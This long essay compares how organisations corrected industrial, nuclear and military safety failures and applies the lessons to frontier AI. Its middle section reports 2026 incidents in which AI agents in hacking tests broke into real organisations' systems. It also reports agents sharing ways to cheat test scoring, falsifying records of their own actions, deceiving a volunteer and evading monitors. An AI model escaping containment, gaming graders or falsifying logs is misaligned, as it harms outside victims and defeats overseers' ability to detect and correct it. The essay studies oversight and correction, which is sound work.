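Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal was losing money, and its managers cut staff and maintenance. When water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate on the night of 2 December 1984, the tank's refrigeration had been off for months, and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. About 40 tonnes of gas drifted over the surrounding slums and killed thousands of people. Three months earlier, safety inspectors at the company's sister plant in West Virginia had warned that a runaway reaction could happen in the same kind of tank, but the company hadn't passed the warning to Bhopal.

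Hausman's caution about plants near closure applies to Union Carbide's factory. It was losing money and the company had been trying to sell it, so a long shutdown would have cost the company little. A frontier developer running out of money would also have little to lose from an accident, and would be tempted to cut its safety team first.

The Bhopal disaster was too big to hide in a large open city, and other governments learned from it quickly. In October 1986 the US Congress required American plants to tell their neighbours about dangerous chemicals. People in Bhopal saw much less improvement. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, and the authorities didn't remove the last 337 tonnes of stored toxic waste from the site until January 2025.

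The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak resembles the theft or escape of a frontier model from a secret laboratory, where a small lapse causes harm outside and only the operator has the evidence. The outbreak ended by itself because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, but an AI agent that could copy itself might keep spreading. The Bhopal disaster is closer to a commercial developer's model injuring people who never bought it, in a country where the parent company's home courts and regulators have little reach.

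### The flaw known before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. But each RBMK rod had a section of graphite beneath it. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, and the reaction there briefly sped up because water also absorbs neutrons. Pressing the emergency stop button when nearly all the rods were raised could therefore cause a power surge.

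One of the two warnings Soviet engineers had before Chernobyl came in November 1975, when an RBMK reactor near Leningrad suffered an accident that damaged its fuel. The authorities kept the accident secret but added a rule that operators must shut a reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in it. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl and went to prison for it, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the manuals never explained the danger. Staff thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the reactor. Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the designers, but this part of his account fits the other evidence.

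In late 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that the reaction sped up over the first 1.5 metres of a manual control rod's descent. The reactor's design institute, NIKIET (1984), reported this in a letter dated 2 February 1984. The designers planned changes to the rods but hadn't made them when Chernobyl exploded 26 months later.

The Chernobyl explosion forced the Soviet Union to correct the design of its RBMK reactors. In August 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* listed planned changes to every RBMK, including longer control rods, more of them and richer fuel. The Soviet government still put most of the blame on the operators, and the IAEA at first largely accepted this. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) shifted the emphasis to the faulty control rods after new Soviet studies.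 Those studies were hard to carry out. The chairman of a later Soviet inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's designers and scientific supervisors had refused to hand over the data recorded by its instruments.

An American accident in the same year as Leningrad's is a good comparison because a state body also ran the plant. On 22 March 1975, a worker at TVA's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when the flame set fire to some foam. The fire burned cables that served several safety systems, and this common-mode failure disabled much of a reactor's emergency cooling. The news was public within days. The two damaged reactors stayed shut for about 18 months, and in 1980 the NRC issued fire protection rules for every American plant, whoever owned it.

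Five years is still slow, and the American industry sometimes failed to share warnings too, as it did before Three Mile Island. But engineers at other plants could read about Browns Ferry and check their own cables, while Soviet operators had no similar chance to learn from the accident at Leningrad.

Every RBMK reactor shared the same flaw, just as every copy of a frontier model shares its faults. The Ignalina measurement resembles an odd safety test result that a model's developer understands but the people running the model never hear about. A developer can update a hosted model much faster than engineers can replace control rods, which gives AI an advantage at the fourth stage of the loop, but not at the second, where someone still has to pass the result on.

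### How long each correction took

The dates of first warnings are the earliest clear signs in the historical record, so managers may have known sooner.

| | First internal warning | Public learned | Correction | Time from warning | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hanford** | By early 1946 | February 1986 | Releases cut by early 1950s; clean-up agreed in May 1989 | About 5 years; 43 years | Health staff; then campaigners, journalists, Washington State and the EPA |
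| **Rocky Flats** | September 1957 | 1970 | Plutonium work stopped in November 1989 | 32 years | Outside scientists, then the FBI and EPA |
| **Sverdlovsk** | Before April 1979 | First press report in October 1979; admission in May 1992 | Programme banned in April 1992 | At least 13 years | Foreign pressure and a change of regime |
| **Chernobyl** | November 1975; surge measured in late 1983 | August 1986 in part, 1992 more fully | Changes from 1986 | About 11 years; over 2 years | The explosion |
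| **Leaded petrol** | March 1922 | October 1924 for workers, 1965 for everyone | First limits in late 1973, US ban in 1996 | 51 years; 73 years | Independent scientists, the EPA and carmakers' needs |
| **Bhopal** | December 1981 | September 1982 | Plant closed after December 1984 | 3 years | The disaster |

The table can't be used to rank types of owner, because the two company cases have the shortest and longest delays. Bhopal's three-year delay doesn't count as a success, because the "correction" was the closure of a plant that had already killed people living nearby. Hanford is the only case in which an operator's own staff clearly improved public safety, by lowering releases, before outsiders knew of the problem. Its health scientists had authority inside the plant and a measurement that managers couldn't easily dispute.

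In most of the cases, the danger was publicized before it was finally corrected, but publicity often wasn't enough. Americans had read about the dangers of lead for half a century before the EPA limited it, and Keswani's warnings were in print for two years before the Bhopal gas leak. In both cases, the government could have acted but chose to believe the company.

### State ownership or secrecy

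The four state cases all involved secrecy, so they can't by themselves show whether public ownership or secrecy slowed correction. Comparisons between cases that differ in only one of these factors are more useful.

Hanford and Browns Ferry both belonged to the American federal government, but the public waited about 40 years to learn of Hanford's iodine and only a few days to learn of the fire at Browns Ferry. TVA also had an outside regulator, the NRC. TVA closed all five of its reactors in 1985 because of safety problems, and couldn't restart the first until the NRC agreed in 1988. Outsiders can thus strongly correct a state operator when its work is open to inspection. Konisky and Teodoro are right that a regulator can hardly abolish a public agency, but it can sometimes stop the agency from running its plants.

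Two private American drug companies offer a similar comparison. Both sold polio vaccine that caused polio, but only Cutter Laboratories' failure became a national lesson. In April 1955 some batches of Cutter's vaccine contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues count 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. Cutter's vaccine was off the market by 27 April, about two weeks after it was licensed. Wyeth's vaccine caused 37 polio cases, but the report on them stayed confidential.

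Political freedom around a secret site also matters. Rocky Flats and Compound 19 were both closed military plants, but scientists near Denver could collect soil outside the fence and publish what they found, while Meselson couldn't enter Sverdlovsk. China's leak at a state-owned vaccine factory in Lanzhou falls in between. Expired disinfectant let brucella bacteria escape in the summer of 2019, and doctors detected the first infections that November. The authorities revoked the factory's licence and eventually reported more than 10,000 cases, though Dhawan and colleagues criticise how little clinical data the authorities released. The delay at this civilian plant was months, compared with 13 years at a military one.

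Secrecy therefore seems to explain more of the long delays than ownership does. Ownership still matters, because a state can make secrecy compulsory and keep out inspectors, while a company usually can't do either without the state's help. Other differences may also have contributed to the delays. Weapons plants were under more pressure to produce than a power station, and the Soviet Union differed from the United States in much besides its secrecy laws. Still, the comparisons suggest that a publicly owned AI laboratory open to an outside regulator could correct its mistakes better than a private one doing classified work.

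### The selection problem

States often take on work that companies refuse or are legally barred from doing. No private firm would have built the Hanford plutonium plant on its own, and a town may run a waterworks because no investor wants it. So a higher failure rate among public operators may reflect harder work rather than less care.

Public operators can look much worse than private ones simply because they run harder sites. Suppose hard sites break a rule in 20% of years and easy sites in 10%, whoever runs them. If 80% of public sites are hard and 80% of private ones are easy, public operators will break the rule in 18% of years and private ones in 12%. Public operators would appear 50% worse, although both were equally careful. Konisky and Teodoro reduce this problem by comparing hospitals with hospitals and allowing for local poverty, but their data can't capture every difference.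 The weapons plants had no private equivalent, so no such adjustment is possible for them.

Famous disasters are also a biased sample. Historians study Chernobyl because the reactor exploded. If the designers had fixed the control rods in 1984, few people outside the industry would know about the flaw. A list of disasters therefore leaves out most faults that operators corrected in time, and makes every kind of owner look worse than it was.

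A second bias favours secret operators. Outsiders can measure a delay only after it ends, so the table omits faults that are still hidden. In 1985 it would have omitted Hanford's iodine releases, which had already been secret for 39 years. Today's table may have similar gaps, and these are more likely to be in classified programmes than at companies that anyone can sue.

A broader count would help, but it is hard to compile. Dhawan and colleagues found reports of 70 accidental laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the community. They chose seven with enough published evidence to study in detail. This was sensible, but it favours accidents that somebody managed to investigate. Studies of AI failures will have the same bias, because developers and governments decide which of their failures outsiders can examine.

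## How each actor responded to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

The AI agent break-ins of 2026 are easier to study than most failures at AI companies, because the developers and the main victim all published accounts of them. An agent is a model that pursues a task by taking its own actions, such as running programs or searching the web. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their agents could hack into computers, so they ran them without some of the safeguards included in the versions they sell. The companies had given the agents practice targets, but some agents broke into real organisations' systems.

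### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **About 26 May** | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
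| **5 July** | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| **7 July** | Hacking tests resume |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| **17 July** | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is safe |
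| **19 July** | A third alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| **20 July** | OpenAI links the two incidents, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| **21 July** | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |

OpenAI blocked the test 55 days after the first observation. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and was a good chance to prevent it. Staff correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, which may have made it seem less alarming than it was.

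On 5 July they had much stronger evidence. They shut down the service the agents had taken over, reported the flaw to the company that made the software, and restarted testing two days later. This dealt with the flaw but not with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand that agents were communicating with each other, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The loop failed at its second stage because the information hadn't reached the people who could act on it.

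Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. The agents had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was behind them.

OpenAI finally discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face after an alert about attacks on its own systems by agents in separate tests. The next day, staff compared notes with Hugging Face and found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. OpenAI's monitoring had detected the threat to OpenAI after missing the completed attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, so Hugging Face might eventually have identified the attacker without OpenAI's help.

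Later that month, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million and full public records of what the agents did, but he didn't sue (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). OpenAI staff described the agents' earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August, and the technical report came out three weeks later. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and the examples of their messages that staff had shown at the conference.

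### The German wiki

OpenAI was less forthcoming about another episode. For about two months starting in May, its agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German website for programmers, to share tips on cheating in tests. The public first learned of this from Reuters on 4 September.

Two outsiders found the German wiki breakout in late August: Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a researcher and former trader. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody had tipped them off. They were searching the public web for signs of unauthorised agents when they came across more than 15,000 edits.

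Some OpenAI employees had known about the wiki hijacking for weeks. According to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It said the episode resembled cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for which incidents to report.

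That defence has some merit, because developers run huge numbers of tests and can't publish every odd result. But this one affected someone else's website. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew about the wiki when it received the letter, but its silence left Congress to learn about the episode from journalists.

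On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. If the report arrived before Reuters published its story, the Commission, which has a legal right to such reports, knew about the episode before the public did. Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to tell anyone.

### Anthropic and the British testers

OpenAI's statement of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

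The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. An outside partner had built the tests, and a setup error had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude model got into a real company's database and gained access to several hundred rows of data. The two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, so without the review the incidents might never have been discovered.

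The first search also missed an incident from January. Anthropic's staff came across it in August while collecting records for an inquiry that outside evaluators at METR had not yet begun. The staff then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. The company said it should have been more careful about accepting Claude's account. The correction was against Anthropic's commercial interest, because it shifted some of the blame from the setup error to the product the company sells.

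Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident while testing models from several developers with internet access deliberately switched on. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of its 122 test runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and used them to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

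AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every test within about an hour. The institute admitted that its general security monitoring had detected the problem only after it happened, because nobody was watching the tests as they ran.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there from 29 July, but spent six in total because OpenAI invited them back twice in August to examine more data.

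METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, sets out the terms:

- The investigators would answer seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions.
- OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important.
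- METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim was to learn how their test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. They had also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records examined contained small falsifications. Future investigators may therefore be unable to trust the evidence agents leave behind.

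OpenAI gave the investigators far more access than outsiders normally get. It supplied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. This was a better arrangement than METR had for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, when readers couldn't know what OpenAI had asked METR to take out.

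But the inquiry into the agents' actions largely left out what the people involved did. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but it wasn't the investigators' job to judge why staff had let the test continue. Those dates also excluded the May observation and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

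The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They had no access to the unreleased model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away.

METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

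Anthropic later agreed to broader terms. METR's inquiry there will last at least eight weeks, and METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents and receive confidential information from employees. Employees' confidence also matters, and OpenAI may have weakened it in October by dismissing METR's technical contact, for reasons that are disputed.

### Governments and courts

American states were among the first authorities to act. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

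The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry begun that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, among other things. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission can compel evidence, but it has to rely on rules against unfair and deceptive business practices, which Congress didn't write to deal with escaped AI agents.

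Congress had less success. Ryan and Casar wrote to OpenAI but had no power to make it reply. Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House of Representatives, which they did in November. Committee chairs can usually issue subpoenas, so OpenAI may find it harder to ignore future letters.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's computer crime law and on AB 316, which rules out the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

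LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Such an order could prevent future harm, whereas compensation would mostly address past harm. But AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents hacked Hugging Face rather than LASST, so the non-profit may have to persuade the court that it is entitled to sue.

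On 2 August, after the attack, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to demand documents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, and had asked about the companies' security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

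*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal cases could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says it is only assessing the companies' replies for now. It also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations in the EU. The Act's exemption for research may weaken a case, but people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

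Security agencies had a smaller visible role. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day AISI discovered its own incident. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force is planning an early-warning system, which may help with the next incident but isn't an investigation of this one. American agencies may have done more in secret.

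International bodies had no power to investigate. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, two months after OpenAI's admission.

### What the organisations changed

Within days, OpenAI shut down the models mainly responsible. By 23 July it had stopped all known work with that family of models, and on 25 July it ended training of the one that had led the attack. It found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

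OpenAI also reversed the rule of thumb that staff had followed on 27 June. Staff must now pause an activity if monitoring raises a serious alarm and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, restricting their internet access and defining who may stop a test. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

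That is OpenAI's own estimate, and the method is less reliable for its next model, Astra. On 26 August the company was still delaying Astra's release while it reviewed its safety practices. By 7 September it was releasing the model, although its tests had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that can block an agent's action, end the test and alert a person. The company also asks outside testers to seal their test environments, check that each task is solvable and tell the model exactly what it may attack. AISI has adopted similar measures and now requires a specific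 reason for giving an agent internet access.

Anthropic then tested its repairs against the incidents. The new blocking monitor reliably caught the behaviour. A second set of monitors, which check records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as having no real consequences. In a simulated repeat of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic published these unflattering results voluntarily. The fifth stage of a feedback loop requires this kind of check, although here the company was assessing its own work.

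### Response times

Response times for organisations that were directly involved start from the first known sign or action. For those that investigated OpenAI afterwards, they start from the company's statement of 21 July.

| Actor | Clock starts | Response | Delay | Depended on a developer's own disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 11 July | Cut the agents off on 13 July | 2 days | No |
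| **AISI** | 25 July | Stopped its tests on 28 July | 3 days | No |
| **OpenAI** | About 26 May | Blocked the test on 20 July | 55 days | No |
| **Anthropic** | January | Stopped its tests on 23 July | About 6 months | Yes, on OpenAI's |
| **Researchers who found the German wiki** | May | Found the edits in late August | About 3 months | No |
| **METR and Redwood** | 21 July | Began work at OpenAI on 29 July | 8 days | Yes, and on an invitation |
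| **Alabama's attorney general** | 21 July | Subpoena in late August | About 5 weeks | Yes |
| **Ryan and Casar** | 21 July | Letter sent before 7 September | Under 7 weeks | Yes |
| **LASST** | 21 July | Sued on 29 September | 10 weeks | Yes |
| **European Commission** | 21 July | Information requests made public by 14 October | Up to 12 weeks | Mostly |
| **Federal Trade Commission** | 21 July | Subpoenas confirmed in mid-October | Up to 12 weeks | Probably |

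The two quickest responses came from organisations that found unusual activity on their own computers. Every public authority that investigated the companies started after OpenAI had blocked the test, so these inquiries didn't help stop the attack, though they can punish the companies or improve their future conduct.

The authorities depended more on Anthropic to disclose its incidents than they did on OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced an attack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to come forward. Anthropic faced no such pressure from its victims, but it had a rival's example to follow and could expect to look worse if the incidents emerged later.

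### The missing state project

These incidents can't show whether a state project would have done better or worse, because no government laboratory was developing comparable models in public view. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had admitted to one, so much of the evidence stems from a single disclosure and the incidents aren't independent trials of private companies.

AISI is the closest public-sector comparison, and it compares well with the companies on speed and openness. But it tests other organisations' models, so it had no product to protect, and part of its job is to warn people by publishing alarming results. A military laboratory that had built the model itself would have had more to lose and might have had no legal right to publish.

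If agents from a classified project had attacked Hugging Face, the company could still have detected and announced the attack. But officials could have refused to confirm where the agents came from, and employees who told Reuters about the German wiki would have risked prison rather than their jobs. Anthropic might never have checked its own tests. However, a classified laboratory might have run the tests on computers without internet access, which would have prevented the break-in.

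## Whether correction can come in time, and whether overlapping checks help

OpenAI and Anthropic could repair their systems after the break-ins of 2026 because the harm was limited. Some people who fear advanced AI think the worst mistake would leave no one able to repair the damage. If they are right, it matters little whether a company, an agency or a regulator learns best from its mistakes.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone. They can practise on weaker systems, but a weak system may behave well for reasons that don't apply to a strong one, such as being unable to escape. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compared the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can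 test on the ground but can't reach once it is in flight.

OpenAI took the opposite view in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), where it argued for releasing more capable models in steps so that people face each new problem while it is still small. Both sides think small failures are useful, but they disagree about how much those failures reveal about later, more powerful models.

Suppose each of ten successive models has an 8% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe (an invented figure). If developers learn nothing from one model to the next, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 57%. If the lessons from each model halve the risk from the next, the chance falls to about 15%. Learning removes most of the risk, but more than half of the remaining risk comes from the first model. Yudkowsky would say that the halving won't happen and that 8% is far too low.

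### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known defence of learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a society is usually safer if it takes small risks, learns from them and gets better at recovering from surprises. His opponents wanted what he called "trial without error", in which nobody may introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it will create. Wildavsky thought this was impossible, because people discover most of those problems only by using the technology. A ban also gives up the technology's benefits and may move the danger elsewhere.

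Wildavsky (1979) kept to this view after the Three Mile Island accident, writing in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a scientific magazine, that the accident showed risk to be a part of life. AEI (2024), an American think tank that favours free markets, used his work to argue against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year. It criticised the bill for assuming that a government committee could choose the right precautions.

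Wildavsky's theory has an exception that is important for AI. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people must anticipate difficulties they couldn't recover from. Yudkowsky claims that advanced AI meets this condition. Someone can therefore agree with Wildavsky about ordinary technologies and still oppose trial and error with the most powerful models.

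Anticipation is also difficult, because people have to know what to prevent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies tend to manage a risk better when they understand its causes, even if the technology is new. Developers can't yet fully explain why their models behave as they do, so a rule written today may guard against the wrong failure.

### Early caution followed by testing

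Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse looked for a way between these positions in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988). They asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and global warming. They had expected to find that regulators had botched the job, but found a fairly sensible set of strategies.

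Trial and error works well, they argued, under two conditions. The effects of a mistake must be bearable, and clear news of it must arrive fairly soon. Pesticides met the second condition badly, since persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. When a technology doesn't meet the conditions, Morone and Woodhouse advise regulators to change the circumstances until it does:

1. Contain the possible harm, and assume the worst about it at first.
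2. Test the most serious dangers under controlled conditions.
3. Watch what happens in use, concentrating on the most important uncertainties.
4. Loosen or tighten the precautions as the evidence comes in.

Genetic engineering came closest to this ideal. In the mid-1970s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited six classes of experiment and allowed others only in secure laboratories, with organisms unlikely to survive outside. Scientists then tested some of the worst cases. As reassuring results came in, the NIH relaxed its rules in stages and eventually dropped most of them.

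An AI developer could follow the same steps by testing a new model in a sealed environment, releasing it to a few users and extending its freedom slowly. This is a more cautious version of gradual release, and it answers part of Yudkowsky's argument because developers wouldn't have to wait for a disaster to learn from. But there are three reasons to doubt that it would work as well for AI as it did for genetic engineering.

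Containment may fail as models become more capable. Early nuclear regulators relied on strong buildings to contain radiation from an accident. By the mid-1960s reactors had become so large that nobody could guarantee the buildings would hold, and regulators had to focus on preventing accidents instead. AI agents have already escaped their test environments, and later ones will probably be better at escaping.

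Tests of AI models may also be less trustworthy than tests of bacteria, because a model might recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over. Bacteria can't do this, so the NIH had no reason to suspect deception and could relax its rules after a good result.

A good safety record is weak evidence about very rare events. In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal for reactors. Morone and Woodhouse calculated that, for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, the goal meant no more than one fatal accident in 10,000 years. A hundred reactors that only just met the goal would have one such accident per century on average, so regulators would need hundreds of years of experience to check whether it was being met. If a developer says its model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a few safe years can't confirm the figure.

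The general record is also less reassuring than it looks, because Morone and Woodhouse credited luck as well as good strategy and left out military technology. Their worst case was global warming, where precautions were expensive and the harm was uncertain and distant. When they wrote, no country had done more than pay for research. Frontier AI resembles warming in that precautions are expensive long before anyone can prove they were necessary.

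### Learning from rocket failures

Rocket launches are a good way to study how organisations learn from rare, expensive failures. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 orbital launch attempts by companies and government programmes in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these, 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had failed were less likely to fail later than those that hadn't. They also kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure a year later, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, after three years they would have about 70% of what they had learned from the failure and 4% of what they had learned from the success.

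They learned much less from failures that did no serious harm. In October 2002, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. In January 2003, foam struck the shuttle Columbia, which broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA grounded its shuttles, and a large investigation recommended 29 changes. Desai advises managers to study near misses instead of waiting for a major failure (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

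These results partly support Wildavsky, since organisations did improve after failures. But the launch industry survived 426 failures, roughly one launch in eleven, and so had many to learn from. The world might not get a second chance after an AI catastrophe. The study may also overstate how much organisations learn from failure, because an organisation that gave up after a failed launch had no later launches to count.

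The more worrying result for AI is that organisations learned poorly from near misses. Gradual release depends on developers treating small failures as seriously as NASA treated the loss of Columbia. OpenAI's quick restart of its hacking tests in July 2026 looks more like NASA's response to the near miss on Atlantis.

### False alarms at the nuclear command

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examines whether American nuclear commanders learned from near misses. According to Robertson's review of the book, Sagan tested two theories. One holds that a well-designed organisation can prevent serious accidents, and the other that accidents with dangerous technologies are rare but inevitable. American nuclear forces were a hard test for the second theory because they had money, discipline and better reasons than almost anyone to be careful.

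On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying towards Florida from Cuba. Someone had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared on the radar. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of the American early-warning system, and bomber and missile crews went on full alert. Three more malfunctions set off the system within months (Kimball, 2019, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*). The early-warning command had known since 1962 that operators could confuse a test with an attack, but it was still making the same kind of mistake in 1979.

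Sagan found several reasons why commanders drew the wrong lessons. They could take a false alarm that didn't start a war as proof that the system worked. Officers protected their units and careers by blaming individuals, and secrecy stopped other units from learning the details. Safer procedures could also make forces slower to fight.

In September 1980, a repairman in Arkansas dropped a socket into a missile silo. It pierced the fuel tank, and the missile later exploded, throwing its nuclear warhead about 200 yards. Sagan writes in *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, that the Air Force blamed a mechanic who died, rather than the designers or the senior officers in charge of the emergency. The secretary of the Air Force called the missile system "perfectly safe".

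The military did learn some of the right lessons, but it took a long time. Sagan credits the Arkansas accident and others with leading the military to adopt less sensitive explosives and devices that stop a warhead from detonating in a fire. According to the National Security Archive, studies in the mid-1970s found four types of nuclear weapon that needed urgent safety reviews. The military kept some older weapons on its highest alert until 1990. Outsiders couldn't easily press for faster change, partly because they lacked the facts. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who investigated the accidents, says the official count of 32 serious accidents leaves out important ones.

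No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. This is evidence that nuclear forces have been careful, but they could also have been very lucky. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1% each year, there would still have been a 45% chance of none in 80 years.

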